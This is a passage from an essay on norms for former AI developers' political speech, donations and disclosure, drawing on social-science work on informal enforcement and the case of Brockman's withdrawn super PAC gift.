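Some researchers want to close these gaps by turning AI development into a profession. In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) describe a developer who discovers that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities and whose managers threaten to replace anyone who objects. Society would be best off if every developer refused to continue, but each one who refuses risks their job. They argue that a binding code would help because the next developer would refuse too, so the company would gain nothing by replacing the first. This seems to work only if companies cannot hire from outside the profession, which would require licensing.

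The British Computer Society, Britain's professional body for computing, recommended in 2024 that people in high-stakes AI jobs be on a professional register with independent standards of competence and ethics. The society has a stake in the idea, since it already awards professional qualifications. American experience with licensing software engineers is discouraging. A specialised licensing exam became available in 2013, but only 81 people took it in five sittings, and the national council that ran it dropped it in 2019.

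A register would also affect former developers much less than current ones. Someone who wanted another job at an AI company would worry about being removed, but a person who leaves to fund campaigns or run for Congress needs no licence to do either. The register could still be useful as a record of who had worked where and when, so that a committee could check what "former OpenAI researcher" meant without relying on the witness.

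### Whether a code changes decisions

In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether the ACM's code of ethics affects developers' decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios about ethical problems at work, and told only some participants to consider the code when answering. Those participants' answers did not differ measurably from the others'.

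The result is limited evidence against codes. Participants answered hypothetical questions, faced no penalty and had no colleagues watching, and a study of 168 people could miss a small effect. The study also did not test what happens when a colleague cites the code against someone in a real dispute. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the experiment, which was adapted from an earlier study of ethical decisions. Other research on software companies is consistent with the result, however. Corrêa and colleagues describe interviews at three Finnish healthcare startups, where developers accepted transparency as an objective but did not formally pursue it. One interviewee said, "Our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule."

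Codes may work better when people expect their peers to follow them. In a 1993 study, Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño surveyed more than 6,000 students at 31 American colleges. Students reported less cheating at colleges with honour codes, but cheating was most strongly related to how much they thought other students cheated. A survey can't prove that peers were the cause, since students who cheat may overestimate how many others do. The finding still suggests that a published code for former developers would achieve little if the best-known of them visibly ignored it.

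### How people enforce rules on each other

The law professor Robert Ellickson described enforcement without officials in *Order Without Law* (1991), his study of ranchers and other landowners in Shasta County, California, where cattle often strayed onto neighbours' land. In some parts of the county the law made the cattle's owner liable for accidental damage, and in others it mostly didn't. Residents often misunderstood the law, but throughout the county they expected good neighbours to control their animals and put right any harm.

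When a cow broke a neighbour's fence, the neighbour usually phoned the owner and let small losses go, keeping a rough mental tally of who owed whom a favour. If the owner kept offending, the victim complained to other neighbours, and truthful gossip was often enough to stop it. A few people went on to threaten or harm the animals. Residents looked down on those who sued a neighbour. Ellickson concluded that close-knit groups, where members have roughly similar power over each other and easily hear about each other's conduct, tend to develop norms that serve their members. He warned that such norms can be bad for outsiders.

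Some former developers belong to groups that are close-knit in Ellickson's sense. Safety researchers in San Francisco, for example, often know one another and move between the same few companies. Their norms could harm outsiders, for example if loyalty to colleagues kept a legislator from learning that a company had abandoned a test. Former leaders worth billions are much less close-knit with everyone else, because almost nobody has as much power over them as they have over others.

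In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that villages and associations that had managed shared forests, fisheries and irrigation for a long time used graduated sanctions, meaning a light penalty for a first or minor offence and heavier ones if it continued. In some Japanese villages, the guards who patrolled common land could demand cash and saké from people they caught. In serious cases the village could cut an offender off from the commons or even banish them. A light first penalty reminds a person who gave in to temptation that others are watching, without making an enemy of them. The monitors also answered to the group, and members had an inexpensive way to settle disputes about whether someone had broken a rule.

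The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) that a social norm exists when enough people know a rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others think they should follow it and might penalise them if they don't. She and Erte Xiao later asked people to divide money with a stranger after telling them what earlier participants had done or had thought right. When the two conflicted, people mostly did what others had done. A former developer deciding whether to declare shares will probably look at what other speakers do before consulting any pledge.

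These three accounts suggest that informal penalties for political conduct are likely to work when other people can see the conduct, share a rule about it, and lose little by penalizing it, and when both sides expect to deal with each other again. The table applies these four conditions to some of the conduct that causes disputes.

| Conduct | Can others see it? | Do they share a rule? | Is a penalty cheap? | Will they deal with each other again? |
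|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioning retained shares | Often not, unless someone asks | Probably, in favour of declaring them | Yes, an interviewer can ask | Yes, if the speaker wants more interviews |
| Giving millions to a super PAC | Yes, in federal filings | No, people disagree sharply | No, if the critics work for the donor | Daily if the donor still works there, rarely afterwards |
| Giving through a 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Usually not | Disputed | Only once someone has found the gift | Depends on the donor |
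| Stating a forecast as a finding | Yes, but few can recognise it | Yes, among researchers | Yes, a public correction is enough | Yes, if the speaker stays in research |
| Repeating a colleague's private remark | Yes, at least by the colleague | Yes | Yes, colleagues stop confiding | Yes, in a small field |

Without a professional body, expectations are easiest to enforce when they protect a colleague's confidences and hardest to enforce when they concern hidden money, which the public has more reason to care about.

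### Greg Brockman's second $25 million

The best-documented case of informal enforcement in AI politics concerns Brockman and Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) reported that the group launched that August with $100 million from backers including Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He and his wife gave $25 million in 2025. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group told the *New York Times* in February 2026 that another $25 million would arrive in the first quarter. The money had not arrived by the end of June.

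At a tense meeting in May, OpenAI staff pressed Chris Lehane, the global affairs chief, to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future, one employee told Transformer. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* also reported that staff were disappointed that the company had supported an Illinois bill to shield AI companies from liability. OpenAI dropped its support within weeks and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger Illinois bill.

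On 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, showed staff a preview of the statement in which the company called Brockman's support personal, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). Jason Wolfe, a safety researcher, welcomed the statement and said he disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, said staff could now show the statement to congressional aides. Both researchers let outsiders see that OpenAI employees objected to a group their president was funding.

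Brockman answered his colleagues ten days later on the company's internal Slack. He wrote that he felt "terrible" that the group "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction for people there, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". He didn't announce this publicly. The *New York Times* reported the message on 30 September, more than three months later and five weeks before the midterm elections.

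Staff had therefore used questions at a meeting, complaints to the policy team and public comments under their own names. None of the reports mentions a strike or a threat of mass resignation. Some employees also gave money to Guardrails Alliance, the rival super PAC. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave it $200,000, and Fearn calculated that he had given at least $428,000 in total to it, another super PAC and three candidates. The public learned of the employees' gifts in mid-July, about a month after Brockman's message, so the gifts can't explain his decision unless he already knew about them.

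#### Why he may have changed his mind

Brockman said the reason for his reversal was the effect on colleagues. Guardrails Alliance attributed it to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, told his supporters that "the pressure is working". Guardrails Alliance and Casar both had an interest in claiming credit. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) linked the decision to an intense backlash.

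Staff pressure in May does not seem to have been the only cause, because the money was due by the end of March and Brockman was already late when staff met Lehane. He may have had his own doubts, since he said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. The group was also embarrassing OpenAI. Days after the company condemned astroturfing, or faking grassroots support, in its statement, the group's nonprofit arm admitted that one of its contractors had run anonymous fake accounts on X.

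OpenAI's policy was also moving away from that of Andreessen Horowitz, the group's other main backer, which had long argued against state regulation of AI. OpenAI had begun to present strong state laws as models for federal law. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave Brockman, its president, a reason to avoid controversy. Staff pressure probably mattered, because Brockman addressed his explanation to staff and gave their distraction as the reason. But outsiders can't tell whether he would have paid if staff had kept quiet.

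The decision had only a limited effect on the group. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given it $50 million, and Reuters found in October that the group was still trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. The missing $25 million might have paid for much more advertising. Most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which relayed WIRED's reporting. Critics within OpenAI probably changed one donor's behaviour, but not the group's basic aim.

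#### If he had already left

If Brockman had resigned in January 2026 and kept his shares, federal filings would still have shown his first gift. But staff could not have raised the second with him on Slack or demanded that Lehane explain it, and OpenAI could have told reporters only that he no longer worked there.

He would also have needed his former colleagues much less. By autumn he was running OpenAI's product work and computing infrastructure, which together had almost 1,500 staff, according to CzechCrunch's *V OpenAI roste moc jednoho muže, ale Altman to není*. Researchers' distrust harms a manager in that position even if nobody resigns, while a retired founder mostly just gets fewer invitations.

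Staff would have had less to complain about, though, because a gift from a former president is easier to see as personal. He would still have had a financial interest for as long as he kept the shares. Colleagues who want a departing leader to promise something, such as publishing any large political gifts, should therefore ask before that leader's last day.

### Who can penalise a former leader

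Journalists are the most dependable enforcers once a person has left, because they can search filings and ask awkward questions without anyone's permission. They can also work fast, as Pirate Wires did with its report on Jacob Coxon's publicity help. They have less power over someone who doesn't need them to reach the public. Elon Musk, for example, owns X and can reach more people than most newspapers can, without taking questions.

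Former colleagues can enforce expectations by publishing records of what someone said in private. In March 2024, days after Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission, Brockman and other founders published old emails showing that Musk had accepted the need to raise billions and had wanted control of the company himself. Readers could compare his lawsuit with his own words. But the founders were defending themselves in court and chose which emails to release. A junior employee who published the same emails would probably have breached a confidentiality agreement.

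Funders could have a strong influence on former staff who run nonprofits. There seems to be no public case of a funder dropping a former developer over political conduct, although a funder could withhold a grant without the public finding out. The roles are reversed in the nearest example, where Brockman was the funder and stopped paying a political group. Funders should probably set only conditions that don't depend on opinions, such as requiring the people they pay to name them when asked, because otherwise they will reward people for agreeing with them.

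Universities lend their reputations to former leaders through fellowships and teaching posts. After Congress released Summers's emails in November 2025, he left OpenAI's board and stopped teaching at Harvard within about a week, and research organisations ended their ties with him. His offence was personal rather than political, and almost everybody agreed with the rule he had broken. Political opinions are different because academic freedom exists to protect them. Yale's decision to end Bandy Lee's appointment shows the danger of employers punishing people for such opinions. A university can more safely require its fellows to declare shares in the companies they discuss.

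Online communities can get answers that formal letters don't. In 2024, an Anthropic co-founder promised to drop non-disparagement terms in reply to questions from users of LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. Anthropic recruits from that community and its safety staff read the forum, so these users were harder to ignore than strangers elsewhere. A former leader who doesn't need the community's good opinion can ignore it.

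Candidates can return direct donations but can only denounce super PAC advertising. Casar urged Democrats to "reject AI billionaires' money" after Brockman's message became public, but there is no well-documented case of a candidate returning money from a former developer. Climate campaigners have been urging candidates to refuse industry money for longer. Joe Biden pledged in 2019 not to take donations from fossil fuel executives, and that September critics attacked him for attending a fundraiser whose co-host had co-founded a natural gas company. His campaign replied that the man had no day-to-day role there. A pledge against AI money would raise the same dispute over every founder who had left but kept shares.

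Investors have the most obvious influence over someone who still runs a company. Tesla's profit fell by 71% in the first quarter of 2025, when Musk was working for the Trump administration, protesters were gathering outside Tesla showrooms, and the company was replacing its best-selling car. In April he told investors that he would cut back his government work, though limits on temporary government service would have forced him to leave soon anyway. Any influence investors had didn't stop him from spending heavily on elections again by 2026. Investors in a former leader's old company have less influence because they can't dismiss someone who has already left. Bruce Freed, who heads the Center for Political Accountability, an American group that monitors corporate political spending, told Fearn that boards should consider the risk from executives' personal political donations. That advice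 doesn't help much with people the board no longer controls.

### How informal enforcement goes wrong

People tend to notice a breach when an opponent commits it. A 2019 meta-analysis of 51 experiments by Peter Ditto and colleagues found that American liberals and conservatives were about equally inclined to judge the same information more favourably when it suited their side. Casar's phrase "AI billionaires' money" would cover Anthropic's founders as well as OpenAI's, but he used it while criticising a group that opposes the rules he supports. Transformer did better when it criticised the undisclosed money behind Public First, a network that shares many of its readers' aims.

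One way to test for this bias is to write the rule without naming anyone. "Donors should say how many AI shares they own when they give to an AI super PAC" applies to both Brockman and Dario Amodei. A rule that applies only to donors who want lighter regulation is a political position, and its supporters should defend it as one.

Some people also use ethical language to punish critics. In 2025, as part of its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode, said his subpoena demanded his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Kwon replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in the case and that it was reasonable to ask who was funding it. Asking about funding is fair, and OpenAI may have had a legal need for the answer, but messages with former employees about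 a state bill have little to do with funding. People who learn that a company may read such messages will also write fewer of them. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great".

Laboratory experiments with strangers show that people sometimes punish good conduct as well as bad. In a 2008 study, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a game in 16 cities in which participants could contribute to a shared fund and then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Participants everywhere punished people who gave little. In some cities they also often punished those who gave more than they did, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment, and the option to punish increased cooperation much less there. Accusations against a former developer may also be retaliation, so accusers should expect the audience to ask when the complaint began.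 If a company first raises a former researcher's ethical failings in the week she testifies against it, it was probably looking for them.

Money is a poor penalty for the very rich. Forbes estimates Brockman's fortune at $25.5 billion, so $25 million is about 0.1% of it, equivalent to $200 for someone with $200,000. Abandoning the second gift left him richer. Ostrom's villagers could rely on fines of cash and saké because neighbours had broadly similar means, unlike former leaders and their critics. Very rich donors can also punish others. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told WIRED that Leading the Future had tried to "intimidate" lawmakers by threatening to spend millions against them. Refusing very rich people invitations, titles and endorsements may affect them more than any financial cost, if they want those things.

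Penalties that a billionaire would hardly notice can end a junior employee's career. Within weeks of Coxon's resignation, strangers were examining his employment dates and an old scholarship. Some of their questions were fair, but each critic adds only one post and nobody decides when the total is enough, so online criticism has no equivalent of the light first penalty that Ostrom describes.

Pile-ons may also fail as punishment. In *The Paradox of Viral Outrage* (2018), Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin showed people offensive social media posts followed by either a few angry replies or many. Participants approved of one person objecting, but when many people objected, they felt more sympathy for the offender and thought worse of each critic. Critics who care about the rule are better off linking to one well-documented complaint than adding their own.

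Graduated penalties would suit both minor and serious lapses. A former researcher who forgets to mention her shares in one interview should get a private message from a colleague and a chance to correct the record. If she keeps leaving them out, a journalist can report it and committees can require a written declaration before they invite her again. A former chief executive who controls billions in shares, employs advisers and has campaigned for a year without mentioning the shares has had enough warning, and an interviewer can reasonably ask about them in public without raising the matter privately first.

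## Who may set such norms, and the arguments for and against them

An interviewer who presses a former chief executive about undeclared shares is relying on a norm that the executive may never have accepted. The norm is legitimate if he should comply with it anyway. People who disagree about whether such a norm is legitimate usually disagree about what former developers owe the public. Some think former developers have a duty to speak, and others think they should hold back. Others are mainly concerned with former developers' financial interests, and some think former developers owe the public nothing more than other citizens do.

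### A duty to speak

The argument for a duty to speak is that former developers know things few other people do and that they helped build the technology. On this view, their warnings are partly a way of answering for their own work, and they have more to answer for than a bystander with the same knowledge.

The usual account of whistleblowing, developed by the philosopher Richard De George, rests on preventing harm. An employee may go public if the company will seriously harm people and managers and internal channels have failed to act. Going public becomes a duty only if the employee also has evidence that would convince an impartial observer, and a good enough chance of success to justify the personal risk. A researcher who left without documents and doubts that Congress will act would be permitted to speak but not obliged to.

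Michael Davis, in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), argued that this account fits real cases badly because whistleblowers usually suffer greatly for speaking out, many expose wrongs that injure nobody, and they seldom prevent harm. He proposed the complicity theory instead. Under it, people must reveal what they know if they learned it through voluntary work for a legitimate organisation and believe, correctly and with good reason, that the organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak.

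One of Davis's examples is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had argued against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. After it exploded, he told a presidential commission what had happened inside his company, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. He could no longer save the crew, so the usual account does not easily explain why he should have testified. Davis argues that Boisjoly would have taken part in the company's misleading version of events by keeping quiet.

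The theory suits AI because a researcher's work stays in use after the researcher leaves. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers, which helped make ChatGPT possible. In a series of public lectures, Christiano (2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He thought developers should probably slow down now. He has also argued that his work on the training method did more good than harm, so he might not accept that he is complicit.

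Any norm about former developers is hard to apply to Christiano, because he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent, and on its safety committee. He gave the lectures in a personal capacity, but unlike most people who have left OpenAI, he can also press for changes from inside.

Davis's theory supports a narrower duty than many people who talk about a duty to warn seem to want, because it concerns what a person knows about a wrong. Someone who knows that a company dropped a test it had promised to run fits it well. Most public warnings don't report a known wrong in this way. For example, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. The theory gives nobody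 a duty to propose a policy, let alone to endorse a candidate. It also applies only to people who are right. Two researchers who leave the same company may disagree about whether building more powerful models is wrong at all, and nobody can yet show which of them has the duty.

The most serious objection is that a duty to speak would fall hardest on the people least able to bear it. A junior researcher may lose shares, friends and future jobs, while a rich founder risks little. Davis replies that morality demands more of people avoiding their own wrongdoing than of people rescuing strangers, so what they stand to lose is a weaker excuse. That seems persuasive for a leader who approved a dangerous release, but much less so for someone who cleaned data for the same model. If complicity is the basis of the duty, the duty should grow with a person's power over the decision, and former leaders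 should be the first to speak, though so far mostly researchers have done so.

### A duty to hold back

The argument for restraint extends the worry about retired military officers' endorsements to AI. People who know the technology from the inside all benefit from the public's trust in them as a group, and any one of them can damage it. An endorser gets all of the benefit of an endorsement but bears only part of the damage to that trust, so without a norm there will probably be too many endorsements.

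In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes issue advocates from honest brokers. An issue advocate tries to narrow a decision-maker's options to the one the advocate prefers. An honest broker lays out the range of options and what is known about each. If asked how the government should get AI companies to test their models, an advocate would argue for one method, such as inspection by an agency. A broker would describe that method along with voluntary testing and liability after an accident, and say what each would probably miss.

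Pielke considered advocacy by experts a normal part of democracy, but he objected to stealth advocacy, in which they present a political preference as if the science required it. Anyone who wants former developers to stay out of elections altogether therefore needs the further argument about shared trust. Pielke also thought groups make better brokers than individuals. A panel of former developers who disagree about regulation could brief a committee on all three kinds of testing, which would be hard for any one of them to do fairly.

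People who expect a catastrophe within a few years will object that losing trust is justified if it leads to a safer law, and retired officers have made the same kind of exception for threats to the Constitution. The best reply is the evidence that endorsements seem to change few votes and can make the other side trust the endorser less. Even someone who is sure of disaster therefore gives up little by not endorsing, and can still testify, publish and campaign for a pause.

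A harder objection is that only one side would hold back. Company executives endorse candidates and donate while still in their jobs, and a norm for former staff would not cover them. If former staff held back, they would leave election campaigns to the people with the most to gain from weak rules. This is a good reason to apply the same expectation to serving executives, though they are unlikely to accept it.

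### Limits on money, whoever gives it

Another view is that it doesn't matter where a donor used to work. The philosopher John Rawls argued that political liberties must have "fair value", meaning that people of similar ability and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy whatever their wealth. A retired AI founder who can pay for a month of advertising in a House primary breaks that condition, and so does a property developer who can.

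Money also buys attention from legislators directly. In an experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet with its members, who were all campaign donors. The group told a random subset of the offices that the visitors had donated. Members of Congress and their senior staff made themselves available three to four times more often when their office had been told. The experiment was small. It also concerned ordinary donors, so someone who gives millions may well have a larger advantage.

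John O'Farrell, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz until he resigned in May 2025, applied this reasoning to AI in *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy* (2026). He called huge political spending "toxic to our democracy" and argued that Leading the Future, a super PAC his former firm helped found, existed to frighten legislators away from AI regulation. He pointed out that its advertisements against Alex Bores contained little about AI. He also opposed the money that Public First spent to help Bores, though he said he understood the impulse.

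O'Farrell never worked for a frontier developer, so a norm for former developers would not cover him, even though he still has money in the firm's funds, with large positions in AI and cryptocurrency, according to the note under his essay. He also disclosed that he might pay for efforts to expose the AI lobby, which is also political spending, though not in support of a candidate. He suggested that the industry spend its money on university courses for politicians and the public, and on policy institutes. Donors would have some influence over these as well, since they can affect whom an institute hires.

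One objection to spending limits is that money is only one source of unequal influence. Jacob Coxon reached more people with a free post than most super PACs do with their advertising, and Geoffrey Hinton can get a meeting with almost any senator. A defender of limits can reply that people can answer an argument, whereas the only practical way to counter $10 million of advertising is to spend another $10 million. Coxon's critics questioned him within days at no cost.

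The other, practical objection is that if donors who want stricter rules stop giving and their opponents don't, they lose whatever influence the money was buying. It is unclear how much that is. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, said on the podcast *Decoder* that industry money spent to defeat candidates who talked about regulating AI had not worked very well. But Bores lost his primary, and a legislator who has seen that may drop an AI bill even if no one spends money to oppose it. Limits would work best if both sides accepted them at once, and neither has offered to.

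### No special norm

One argument against such norms is that former developers took no oath and accepted no public office. Most duties that limit people's political freedom come from a role they agreed to, such as judge or general, and a software job is not such a role. On this view, former developers may speak, donate and run for office like anyone else, and people who dislike what they say can argue back.

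The companies would also benefit most from a norm of silence, since former staff are among the few people who can contradict them. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) covered reports in October that OpenAI had dismissed safety experts. If the reports are accurate, the company would clearly benefit from the idea that decent people leave quietly. Aronoff's *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* (2026) made the related argument that executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of regulation. Debate about critics could shift in the same way, from whether a former researcher's warning was true to whether the researcher hired a publicist.

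John Stuart Mill worried in *On Liberty* (1859) that social pressure could restrict people more thoroughly than law, because it reaches further into their lives and leaves fewer ways to escape. A person can challenge an unconstitutional law in court but has no similar way to contest a reputation for being difficult.

One objection is that former developers neither receive nor seek the same treatment as other citizens. Television producers invite them because of where they worked. If they use their former jobs to gain credibility, they should accept the duties that come with it, such as disclosing what they own and how they know what they claim. Opponents of a special norm can accept these duties and still argue that former developers need no norm of their own, because any expert who uses a credential in public, such as an economist or a nuclear engineer, has the same duties.

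This seems mostly right, except that few outsiders can check a former tester's claims, while other economists can usually check an economist's because they have the same data. That is a reason to expect former developers to take more care with their evidence than we expect of most experts, but not a reason to keep them out of elections.

### Four tests of a legitimate norm

Philosophers and social scientists have mostly studied legitimacy in governments, courts and public services, but four of their tests also suit an informal norm. These tests cover how people make and apply a rule, so supporters of opposing policies could agree on them.

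People whom the norm binds should have had a say in it. In the long-lasting systems for managing forests and fisheries that Elinor Ostrom studied, most people affected by the rules could help to change them. Having a say may also make people more likely to comply. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and 804 of them again a year later. Their belief that the authorities were legitimate was a better predictor of whether they said they obeyed the law than their fear of punishment, and they judged legitimacy largely by whether officials treated people fairly. Tyler relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour, which is a weakness, but a norm that no police enforce presumably depends even more on people thinking it fair.

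The norm should apply equally to allies and opponents. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that officials who announce one rule and apply another have failed to make law at all. Informal critics often apply norms unequally, for example by noticing only the other side's donors.

The reasons for the norm should be public, and people should be able to revise it. Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed both requirements in the late 1990s for health insurers that refuse to pay for some treatments. They thought patients would never all agree on which treatments to fund, but could accept a refusal as fair if the insurer published its reasons, relied on considerations that fair-minded people would consider relevant, let patients appeal, changed its policy when new evidence arrived, and had someone enforce these conditions. Disagreement about AI is at least as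 deep, and evidence about it changes faster.

### Who could set a norm

The companies, former staff, legislators and the public could each try to set a norm, and none of them passes all four tests easily.

| | Did those bound have a say? | Same for allies and opponents? | Are the reasons public? | Can people revise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | No, former staff have no vote | Unlikely, since critics cost a company more than friends do | Not reliably, given OpenAI's secret exit terms before 2024 | Only the company can |
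| Former staff | Yes, for those who take part | Only if people with opposing views write it | Yes, if they publish their arguments | Yes, easily |
| Legislators | As voters and witnesses | In a general law, yes | Yes, in hearings and debates | Yes, but slowly |
| The public | Very little | Depends on who is attracting attention | Rarely, since critics have many different reasons | Constantly, and without notice |

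AI companies have the weakest claim to set such norms, because the norms would mostly govern criticism of them. In May 2024 Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former OpenAI director, argued in *The Economist* that the company's "experiment in self-governance" was not enough to make it serve the public good without regulation, as Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) reported. If they are right that a company cannot be trusted to govern itself, it should not set rules for people who have left. Companies can still limit their own political spending, as Anthropic has done by ruling it out for its planned public benefit fund. The fund would be large, starting with 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge Contrasts With Elon Musk's SpaceX Stock Price* (2026).

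Former staff are better placed to write these norms, since they know the temptations and would be bound by the rules. But a drafting group would probably draw mostly on people who left over safety, who are organised and tend to know one another. Those who left to start a company or an investment fund are less likely to volunteer, and a code written without them would look like the safety side's rules for everyone else. This mattered less for the "Right to Warn" letter, because it made demands of companies. A group writing duties for other people should include some who oppose regulation and give them a real chance to block a clause.

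Legislators have a democratic mandate but can do little by law. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the government may not limit independent campaign spending to equalise people's influence, though it upheld disclosure rules. A statute forbidding former AI staff to endorse candidates would almost certainly fail in court. Members of Congress also have a personal interest in the outcome, because campaign spending helps or threatens them.

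Lawmakers have more room to make speaking safer. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He sees signs that supermajorities might support protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, though he is less confident of this than of tighter controls on chip exports. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. A committee needs far less agreement to ask every witness on AI, including company witnesses, what AI shares they hold. Asking this would probably do more to establish a habit of disclosure than any pledge.

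The public ultimately decides which norms matter, because politicians and journalists respond to it, but it has no way to agree on a text. A citizens' assembly could write one. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 brought together 99 members of the public, chosen to be broadly representative, to hear evidence and recommend policy on abortion and other subjects, and voters in a later referendum approved a change. Convening an assembly only to decide whether a few hundred people should declare their shares would be excessive, but it might be worth adding the question to one already meeting on AI policy.

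### Toner's argument against relying on one person

Most conduct norms are meant to help the public judge which speakers deserve trust. Helen Toner has given a reason not to rely too heavily on that judgment. In an interview the day after the midterm elections, the host of *Decoder* asked her whether Sam Altman was trustworthy. She said her view was clear, but that if our hopes for the future depend on a single person being trustworthy, we are in a bad position. She therefore wants different structures and more people involved, with more perspectives, according to Infobae. She also said she would of course vote to dismiss Altman again.

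Altman partly agrees with Toner. A week earlier, Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026) reported a podcast interview in which he said that many people trust only themselves to build this technology because the stakes are so high. He named no one, but the podcaster had just asked about Mira Murati, Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who all left OpenAI and started rivals. Altman prefers several competing laboratories to one that holds all the power. But if the laboratories' leaders trust mainly themselves, competition gives people outside the industry no way to check any of them, so Toner's structures would have to include outsiders.

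The obvious objection to her argument is that OpenAI's board was a structure of this kind, and its dismissal of Altman did not last. Such structures work only if people accept their decisions, and OpenAI's staff and investors did not. A supporter could reply that the board failed because it was the only check inside the company and had no regulator or law behind it, so the lesson is to build more than one check.

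Applied to former developers, Toner's argument favours norms that let other people check a claim over norms meant to show that the speaker is a good person. Giving away shares is evidence of sincerity, but publishing the date of a test, or asking a committee to demand the records, lets a stranger who doubts the speaker find out whether the claim is true. The argument also counts against leaving the norms to one admired figure. If Hinton wrote a code, many people would follow it out of respect for him, and it would lose much of its force the first time he made a serious mistake.

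### Two illustrative codes

Neither of these codes exists. They are deliberately far apart, and each is short enough for a person to remember. A strict code might read:

> Former frontier AI developers should sell all their shares in AI developers as soon as the law and the company allow. A promise to give the shares away does not count. Until they have sold, they may testify if a committee or court invites them, but they should not campaign or donate. They should wait two years after leaving before they endorse a candidate, pay for election spending or run for office. When they discuss a former employer, they should say when they worked there and label their forecasts as opinion.

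A permissive code might read:

Under one proposed norm, former employees of frontier AI developers who speak or spend money publicly on AI policy would disclose when they left, what part they played in any decision they criticise, what AI shares they hold and roughly what those are worth, who pays them, and what any contract forbids them to say. They would also publish their political gifts, including gifts to nonprofits. They would otherwise be free to say what they think, give what the law allows, and support candidates or run for office whenever they like.

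The strict code rests mainly on the argument for holding back, with a rule about shares added to remove conflicts of interest. It includes a sentence about promises because they vary so much. Canelakes described the Anthropic founders' pledge to give away most of their wealth as voluntary and revocable. According to Zvi's newsletter *AI #195*, Coxon had been reluctant to give up his OpenAI equity but had pledged to donate it by 19 November. Under the strict code, he would still have to stop campaigning until he had handed the shares over.

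A serious fault of the strict code is that a private company could keep a critic from campaigning by refusing to let the critic sell their equity. OpenAI threatened in 2024 to use its power to block sales. Fuller would have called the requirement to sell a rule that some people cannot obey. An exception for people who have asked to sell and been refused would fix most of the problem.

Selling shares does not guarantee trust either. Altman held no OpenAI shares, as the strict code requires, but he told the podcaster that this had been a mistake because it confused people about why he was running the company.

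The permissive code treats former developers as ordinary citizens who use a credential, and it depends on audiences making good use of what they hear. Experiments on disclosure give some reason to doubt that they will, since listeners often discount biased advice too little. The code may work better with legislators than with television viewers. Toner, whose research centre at Georgetown University briefs legislators, said that Washington has a knowledge gap on AI but that congressional advisers know more than people give them credit for.

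### Three trial cases

The three people described here are invented, as is Larkfield AI, the company they all left. Victor Lund co-founded it and resigned three years ago. He owns $500 million of its shares and has just given $10 million to a super PAC that supports candidates who want light regulation. Hannah Pryce tested its models until four months ago and owns no shares. She has given a dozen interviews, and in one she urged viewers to vote for a senator who wrote a testing bill. Tom Aguirre left the board ten months ago to run for Congress. He owns no shares and once voted to release a model that later helped criminals break into a hospital's computers.

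| | Strict code | Permissive code | What explains the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lund, the founder | He should have sold his shares before giving | The gift is fine if he declares it and his shares | Whether declaring a conflict of interest is enough |
| Pryce, the researcher | The interviews are fine, the endorsement is not | Everything is fine if she gives her dates and declares who pays her | Whether endorsements use up trust that belongs to her colleagues too |
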